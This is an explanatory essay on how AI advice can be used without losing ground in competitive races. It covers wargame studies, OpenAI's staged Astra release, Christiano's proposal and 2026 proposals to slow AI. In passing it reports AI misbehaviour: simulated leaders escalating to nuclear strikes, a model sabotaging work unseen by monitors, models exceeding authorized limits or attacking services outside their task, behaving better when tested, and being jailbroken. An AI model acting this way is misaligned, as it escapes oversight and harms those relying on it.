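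Researchers have tried to learn how AI would behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose among 27 kinds of action, from negotiating to launching nuclear weapons. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most prone to extreme choices.

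More recently, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested frontier models in simulated nuclear crises and described their reasoning as sophisticated. But a model that reasons well in a game can still be a poor guide to a real crisis. In a game, the designer chooses the scenario and the possible actions, nobody dies, and a model may escalate because its training data contains many dramatic stories about war. The models in the 2024 study are also several generations old.

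These games also have models choose actions as a president would, so they don't test an adviser's job, which is to find the flaws in somebody else's plan. A better test would give human players an AI adviser, vary how long they had to listen to it, and compare their decisions with those of players without one.

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made surprisingly little difference, and the simulated players disagreed with each other much less than the experts did. A government that asked several such models for advice might mistake their agreement for the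 result of a real debate.

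## Getting advice without falling behind

An organization that would fall behind if it stopped for long can still change when it asks for advice and what it does while it waits. Five procedures help, and the case for them rests mostly on arithmetic. They work best roughly in the order below, because each leaves less for the next one to do.

### Ask about fewer decisions, and ask earlier

The quickest way to save time is to skip the consultation on decisions that are easy to undo. Consider the company whose adviser answers in ten minutes but whose staff then spend two days reading and arguing. Suppose one easily reversed decision in 20 goes wrong and takes three days to undo. Undoing these mistakes takes an average of 0.15 days per decision, so the company saves about 1.85 days each time it goes ahead without asking.

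This fails when someone wrongly labels a decision as reversible, such as releasing an update that deletes customers' files. If one decision in 200 is a permanent mistake that does as much harm as a year's delay, the average loss is 1.8 days per decision, which cancels almost all of the saving. Managers in a hurry also have a reason to call everything reversible. One remedy is to first ask the adviser only whether the decision can be undone, which takes ten minutes, and keep the two days of argument for decisions that can't.

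Many of the remaining decisions will draw objections that the company can predict and settle before the race begins. For example, a developer knows months ahead that someone may object that its next model could help hackers, so it can decide then which test results would delay the release, what repairs would be enough and who has the final say. When the results arrive, the staff only have to check them against the rule. Setting the rule early also makes it harder for them to lower the standard once they know what they would have to give up to meet it.

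OpenAI had a rule of this kind for its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts a model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI still had to strengthen its safeguards, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks.

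Rules written in advance miss whatever nobody foresaw, and they can go out of date. They can also lead people to stop looking for problems once a model scores just below the limit.

### Review the work while it is under way

Suppose a company needs 12 weeks to develop a product and four weeks to review it with an AI adviser, and the review finds a fault that takes one week to fix. If the review starts when development ends, the product launches after 17 weeks. If the adviser instead reviews each part as the team finishes it, the review is over by week 12, and the product launches after 13 weeks because only the fix adds time.

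An early objection may also take less time to address. The company whose model deletes backups needs four weeks for repairs now that the model is ready to release. It might have needed two days if someone had objected while the engineers were still deciding which files the model could touch.

The saving shrinks if the team changes the design late, because the adviser must repeat some of the review. The table assumes the change comes at the end of week 12 and the company does its repairs and any repeated review one after the other.

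| Schedule | Launch after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Review after development | 17 weeks | n/a |
| Review alongside, no late change | 13 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Review alongside, half of it repeated | 15 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Review alongside, all of it repeated | 17 weeks | None |
| Same, and the new design needs its own one-week repair | 18 weeks | One week lost |

In the last case, the company has spent a week repairing a design it then abandoned. With these figures, the saving disappears once repeated reviews and wasted repairs add up to four weeks. The company can reduce that risk by first reviewing the parts least likely to change, and by setting a date after which design changes need a strong reason. It should also keep a short review at the end, because some faults appear only when the parts work together.

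A check that runs alongside the work may come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions while it works for customers and can pause or end a task. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss bad behavior or intervene only after a harmful action has occurred. OpenAI also required Astra to pass tests that it behaved as intended before letting its own staff use it. A step that can't be undone needs a check like this beforehand, even if it causes delay.

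### Ask for the cheapest repair

An adviser that objects should also name the easiest change that would meet its objection. For the model that deletes backups, engineers might need only three days to remove its ability to delete anything, and they could restore that ability after a proper repair.

When we separated the time spent asking for advice from the time spent following it, one plan in ten drew an objection that took six weeks to meet, which added an average of 4.2 days per plan. If half of those objections could be met in three days, the average would fall to 2.25 days. That would save the company 1.95 days per plan, almost as much as cutting the two days its staff spend reading and arguing.

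But the easiest change may only hide the fault. A model that can't delete files might overwrite them, so the adviser should also suggest a test for whether the fault remains. Some faults are hard or impossible to fix, and managers who dismiss every objection that lacks a quick answer will end up heeding only the minor ones.

### Release the part that nobody disputes

If an objection concerns only part of a plan, the company can go ahead with the rest. OpenAI did this when it released Astra on September 3, 2026. It started with a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, its access program for cyber defenders, and planned to give paying customers access soon afterwards. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and more defenders would be able to do so later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

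In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary, restricted version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates that an attack works. With Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed 92%. OpenAI could therefore sell Astra for other work while it tested the disputed capability with people it had vetted.

Vetted defenders can also use that time to repair software. In November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated all 81 flaws the model found as high severity and had already released fixes for many of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a European review that used several developers' models, including some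 available through Daybreak, to examine 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

Staging also had drawbacks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI avertit que GPT-6 Astra excelle à contourner les défenses cyber*, paying subscribers were frustrated by the wait, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized within hours for a chaotic launch. OpenAI had warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

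The restriction also left some risk of misuse. In a test of tricks for getting help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure should be much lower, because the test left out OpenAI's other safeguards and someone who has failed ten times will probably fail again. But OpenAI thinks any model of this kind can probably be fooled by some tricks that work on many different requests.

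Other risks were unrelated to the features that OpenAI held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without the company's monitors noticing. A model that can do this might do it during any kind of work, so limiting its cyber features only partly addresses the risk.

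Staging therefore depends on separating the disputed part from the rest. OpenAI couldn't easily do that with GPT-6.1, which did not reliably stay within its authorized limits, and it shelved the whole model. Training can sometimes be divided similarly. OpenAI paused training in September and resumed it in October with its models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

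A company may also release the disputed part simply because enough time has passed, but new evidence is a better reason. Before offering GPT-6 Cyber to customers, OpenAI tested whether the model would attack a computer service outside its assignment, as earlier models had done in July. Without special safety instructions, it left the service alone in 99.93% of tests. This evidence is imperfect because, as The Insider notes, OpenAI still worries that a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual.

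### Letting AI compete while people think

These procedures make a delay shorter or less harmful. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed "decoupling deliberation from competition" to stop delay from mattering at all. Deliberation here means working out what we want, learning about the world and settling our disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Christiano worries that competition pushes people to hand work to the first available AI, when they would otherwise wait for one whose judgment they trusted more than their own.

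Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who would both like several years to think. They could agree to stop competing, but then they would have to give up fighting and any economic activity that might later put one of them ahead. Christiano suggests that each could instead have an AI that earns money, protects its owner and fights if necessary. Once Alice knows what she wants, she tells her AI how to use the influence it has gained. If both AIs do their jobs well, neither owner loses anything by thinking for longer.

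These systems would make sure that the principal can still decide, rather than help it decide better as an adviser does. If the systems worked, people who stop to take advice would no longer lose out to their competitors for doing so.

The proposal requires AI that stays loyal to Alice while it gathers power for her, even though she doesn't yet know what she wants. Christiano warns that the proposal could make matters worse if the AI is disloyal. The best way to compete might then be to build AI that itself wants to compete, and Alice could end up competing with her own AI.

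Her AI also has to compete as well as AI built with less care. Earlier we used growth rates of 8% a year for cautious companies and 10% for hasty ones. If Alice's wealth grows at the first rate and Bob's careless AI makes his grow at the second, her share of their combined wealth falls from half to 45% after ten years of thinking and to 29% after 50. Careful AI probably does cost more to run now, partly because monitoring it takes computing power. A small handicap barely changes Alice's share if she thinks for a month, but greatly reduces it if she thinks for decades.

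### Can thinking be kept apart from winning?

One difficulty is that people think partly by talking to each other, and they may not talk honestly. If Alice and Bob discuss their differences, each has a reason to mislead the other, and to get smarter sooner so they can do it better. A commenter on the proposal worried that persuasion might become so powerful that Alice couldn't tell whether Bob, or an AI speaking for him, was arguing in good faith. Small groups whose members trust each other could still think together, but outsiders wouldn't believe their conclusions.

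Christiano agrees that this is a serious problem and says he has no clean solution. Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time, but one of them might turn hostile before they met again. They could also agree early on not to manipulate each other, but someone would have to define manipulation and enforce the agreement.

Christiano himself raised the objection that competition keeps people reasoning well. A community that reasons badly normally loses ground to others that reason better, but if AI protected its position perfectly, it could keep its money and go on reasoning badly forever. Wei Dai, who has debated these questions with Christiano for years, suggested that good habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because people adopted them to avoid being conquered, and that without such pressure a society's reasoning might drift and get worse.

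Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of widespread, permanent decline of this kind. Dai conceded he had no direct evidence that a decline would be permanent, but said he already saw severe backsliding. He thought bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20%, with half of that coming from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. He thought competition might prevent perhaps half of those mistakes.

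Christiano suggested keeping some of the discipline of competition by letting people compete in safer ways, as when countries try to be better places to live than their neighbors. He was more worried that people would use AI to lock in a bad idea before they had a chance to change their minds, so he favored restricting some kinds of binding commitment.

Another critic doubts that even loyal AI would let values escape competition. An AI that gathers power for Alice will have to design more capable successors and check that each one still serves her. An AI that doesn't care what its successors want can skip those checks and spread faster. Over many generations, AI that cares less about preserving anyone's values would become more common. The critic sees at least a 30% chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely.

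Christiano's proposal relies on careful AI being able to copy whatever works for careless AI and use the gains for its owner later. The critic answers that careful AI can't copy skipping the checks without risking the loyalty that makes it worth having. How much this matters depends on how long the checks take. If they take an hour for each new generation, Alice loses almost nothing, but if they take a year while her rivals redesign their AI every month, she will soon be far behind.

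The balance of power also affects what people can agree on. If Alice and Bob negotiate slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, one may become far more powerful before they reach a deal. The stronger one then has less reason to accept the fair terms that both would have chosen when neither knew who would win. Christiano's best guess, which he did not think very likely to be right, was that rivals would first make quick agreements so that people could take years to think without losing heavily.

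## Rules and agreements that make caution affordable

Rivals who want time to think could agree to slow down together. Whether a promise would be enough depends on what each could gain by breaking it. Suppose two companies have each built a model that may have a serious fault, and each must either wait for repairs or rush it out. The table gives one company's payoff in two versions of this game.

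| | If its rival waits | If its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 4 | 0 |
| It rushes, in a *trust dilemma* | 3 | 2 |
| It rushes, in a *prisoner's dilemma* | 5 | 2 |

In both versions, a company that waits while its rival rushes gets nothing, so it can't afford to be cautious alone.

In a trust dilemma, each company prefers to wait as long as the other does. If *p* is the chance that its rival waits, waiting is worth 4*p* on average and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Waiting is better when

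$$4p > 3p + 2(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Two such companies may both rush only because each suspects the other of rushing. They can prevent this by making a promise they both believe, or by letting each other see their schedules.

In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and waiting is worth 4*p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival waits. Rushing is worth more even when the rival is certain to wait, so a promise alone is useless. The companies need a rule that punishes rushing. If a company that rushes can expect to lose *F*, waiting is better when *p* > 2 − *F*. An expected penalty of 1 only cancels the gain from rushing against a rival that is certain to wait, while anything above 2 makes waiting better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that rush, the penalty has to be twice as large.

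Quick inspections also reduce the gain from cheating. In the model from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state that breaks an AI agreement has about a 50% chance of winning the resulting race if its rival notices at once, and a much better chance if its rival notices late. Suppose winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster for both. Cheating is then worth 0.8 times as much as keeping the agreement if the rival notices at once, but 1.44 times as much if late detection raises the cheating state's chance of winning to 90%.

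### Which game are AI developers playing?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer gains a decisive lead if it alone speeds up and becomes obsolete if it alone holds back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the race between states as a trust dilemma, in which the best outcome for a state is mutual restraint, followed by racing alone, then everyone racing, and finally holding back alone.

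Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous the race is. Suppose rushing in the prisoner's dilemma has some chance of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. If that chance is 20%, rushing alone is worth 4 on average, the same as waiting together, and at any higher risk the companies are in a trust dilemma. If it is 40%, rushing alone is worth 3 and rushing together 1.2, so waiting is better if the rival is more than about 55% likely to wait.

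*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two states competing to build superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause without any agreement. If they fear it somewhat less, they may both prefer to pause but not trust each other to do so, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. If they fear it less still, both race, especially when nearly level.

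A pause is harder to sustain when the winner's prize is bigger, and easier when there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The paper is a preprint, and nobody knows whether 15% is close to the true risk. But the leading American AI companies are close together in the race, and in the model that is when a pause is hardest to sustain.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

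In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that it didn't make sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued in its new policy that if careful developers stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

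In the two games, the old promise meant accepting a payoff of 0 whenever a rival rushed. A company with a long lead may still finish first even if it waits alone. If that raised the payoff for waiting alone from 0 to 3, waiting would be the best choice in the trust dilemma whatever the rival did. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and it will rarely have a long one in such a close race.

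Chris Painter of METR told Time the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with AI's capabilities. He worried that without fixed limits, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

The old promise might also have influenced rivals. In a trust dilemma, a rival that believed the promise would do best by waiting too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The rival would take advantage of the promise only in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's decision therefore makes most sense if it thought its rivals would rush anyway.

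*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much one company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. In its main example, three developers each use half their computing power to make AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one developer nearly stops this research, the other two reduce their share of computing power only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three nearly stop, it falls to 6%.

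The example supports Anthropic's view that acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. But a critic of the February decision could reply that cutting the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be an enormous achievement for one company. The 75% is an assumption, like much else in the model, so the comparison is more informative than the exact figures.

Anthropic postponed a training run that November without waiting for its rivals. The February change therefore didn't rule out pausing alone, but it gave outsiders less reason to expect a pause.

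### The proposals of 2026

That June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company said all the leading developers would have to join and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, doubted that the company really wanted to slow down.

The proposals that followed differ in whom they bind, who checks and what a violator loses.

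| Proposal | Who is bound | Who checks | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | Evaluators the companies let in | Reputation |
| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | Reputation |
| US–China dialogue, September | Neither country has to slow down | Nobody | Nothing |
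| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Anthropic | Anthropic | Reputation |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Developers at or near the frontier | An agency or testers it licenses, plus embedded evaluators | Permission to train, use or release the model |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds, November | Frontier developers that accept them | Not specified | Not specified |

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior staff at several leading developers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier." They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

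Amodei took up the phrase in September, when he proposed embedded evaluators, common limits for developers in democratic countries and talks with authoritarian governments. The evaluators' most important job would be to verify that companies keep their promises about pace. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass.

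Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and the audit results can stay private.

Without a speed limit, more safety work may achieve less than it seems to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race in which raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the developers respond by racing faster. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers the risk to about 4%, but that limit nearly stops the research. With the safety share still at 5%, a common limit that delays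 the most capable AI by at most a year leaves the risk at 47%.

According to Axios, the United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel. It might help each country learn about an accident in time to avoid repeating it, but it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is developing AI.

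### A compulsory wait

Amodei's November essay went further by outlining a law. Under the terms reported in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. A government agency or testers it licensed would examine the models, and the authorities could block any of those three steps if a model posed an unacceptable risk.

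A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next generation. The agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days and exempts safety and security research. Gould and Bostock forecast that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

A compulsory wait before using a new model would reduce the extra delay from heeding an AI adviser. Suppose the adviser objects to using the model for research, and the repairs take four weeks. If the wait is 60 days, the developer can finish the repairs within it, so heeding the objection adds no delay. If the wait is 14 days, the repairs add two weeks.

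The final part of the law would block models that reached certain capability levels without safeguards to match. OpenAI proposed similar thresholds the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. OpenAI argued that shared standards would stop careful developers from losing ground to careless ones.

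OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the proposal to a November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A developer close to a threshold would also have a reason to choose a test that made its model look weaker.

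In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, backed by an international authority that could inspect them. The 2026 proposal is less specific about enforcement. It doesn't name an enforcer or give a number for the first threshold.

Of these proposals, only Amodei's law would impose the kind of penalty a prisoner's dilemma requires, and it was still only an outline in early December. Tech Trenches notes that he named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. Some lawmakers want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

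### Can anyone check?

Even a strict law would fail if developers could hide violations. Mowshowitz worries that a developer could fill in a required risk report without following its spirit, and that tests and audits may have no consequences.

Embedded evaluators could see more than an auditor who reads reports. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. But Aditya Sinha objects in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company invites its own evaluators and keeps a limited power to redact their findings. For example, when METR reported on Anthropic that November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei's law could fix this if the agency chose the evaluators and could read the material withheld from the public.

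No one outside Anthropic checks its 14-day wait either. An evaluator would need a log of every job that used the new model and would have to decide which jobs counted as safety research. An experiment on how to stop a model from deceiving people might also show how to make it more capable.

### Would a common rule protect the leaders?

Smaller companies fear that the leaders will write the rules to suit themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who argues that only the biggest developers could afford the lawyers. Bigger rivals object too. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers.

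Fixed costs do hurt small companies more. If testing, audits and evaluators cost a developer $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter 2026 rate, but 10% of the budget of a challenger that spends $1 billion a year.

The compulsory wait might help challengers, though. It would apply to models much more capable than earlier frontier models, so a company still catching up could presumably use its new models at once while the leaders waited. A rule that delayed everyone equally would instead tend to preserve the existing order, so a careful leader could wait with less risk of losing its lead, but a challenger would have reason to dislike the rule.

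David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replied that the company's leaders were sincere. They may well be, but sincere people can still write rules that favor their own company.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge for another reason. UA.News reports that he thinks companies usually capture regulators over years and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public. But not all of Anthropic's lobbying has been public. In October, a 37-page draft bill leaked that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden some state safety rules. After critics objected, Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei's November outline let states impose stricter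 rules in most areas.

### The customers who sued

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani reports that they accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. As evidence, they cite the employees' letter and the endorsements that the other companies' leaders gave Amodei's September essay on the day he published it.

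The subscribers object to a private agreement among rivals, which is the quickest remedy for companies caught in a race. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to the companies asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

As Sinha observes, none of the endorsements named a rate of progress, so the companies can argue that they agreed on nothing definite. A useful agreement on pace would have to be definite, which would make it easier to challenge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that, under Justice Department guidance, whether some joint work on standards is lawful depends on its effects. A court might therefore treat an agreement on safety tests differently from one on prices.

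Customers could end up better or worse off. If developers did less research, they could use the freed computing power to serve customers, who might get faster answers now but would wait longer for better models.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety talks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman didn't think companies needed to wait for a waiver before starting work, and that Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX." In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was still advising developers on how to reduce the legal risk. A law that set the pace for everyone would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be following Congress's rules instead of an agreement among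 themselves.

### What if China doesn't wait?

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If the lead is nine months, the compulsory wait adds 75 days to each new generation of American models, and Chinese developers keep their present pace, the lead would be gone within four generations.

It might last longer than that, because later American releases could slow Chinese developers too. Amodei also wants to slow China directly by restricting its access to advanced chips and making American models harder to steal or copy. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

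But trying to slow China down makes it harder to win China's cooperation. Tom's Hardware quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, as calling the proposed agreement a club whose founders had drafted the rules before announcing the guest list. Sinha compares Amodei's plan to the case in the model by Roussel and colleagues where the leader pauses and the follower sprints. He argues that a greater fear of catastrophe would stop the follower, not a shortage of chips. The gap between the two states also matters in that model, so chip controls could still change the outcome, though they would do little to build trust.

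A treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. Sinha points out that the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Amodei models a speed limit on the agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data center training a more powerful AI looks the same as one answering users' questions. Unless both countries admitted inspectors or put monitoring devices on their chips, each would have to guess at the other's pace.

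### When the regulator is wrong

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy and none to making the officials who could switch it off trustworthy. American developers have already had some experience of this problem. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, citing national security concerns that it didn't define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

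The two versions of Anthropic's proposed law treat this risk differently. Under the leaked bill, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. That standard would prevent many mistaken blocks, but it could leave a dangerous model running while lawyers argued about whether the risk was imminent. Amodei's November outline would let the authorities act sooner, under clear procedures that others would have to write.

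If an agency needlessly extended the wait for every frontier developer, their relative positions would stay the same, as they would after a false alarm from a shared adviser. But if it wrongly blocks one developer's model for a month, the others get a month's head start. An agency that wants companies to report their own doubts should be especially careful about such blocks, because a company that expects one may prefer not to ask its AI adviser whether there is a problem.
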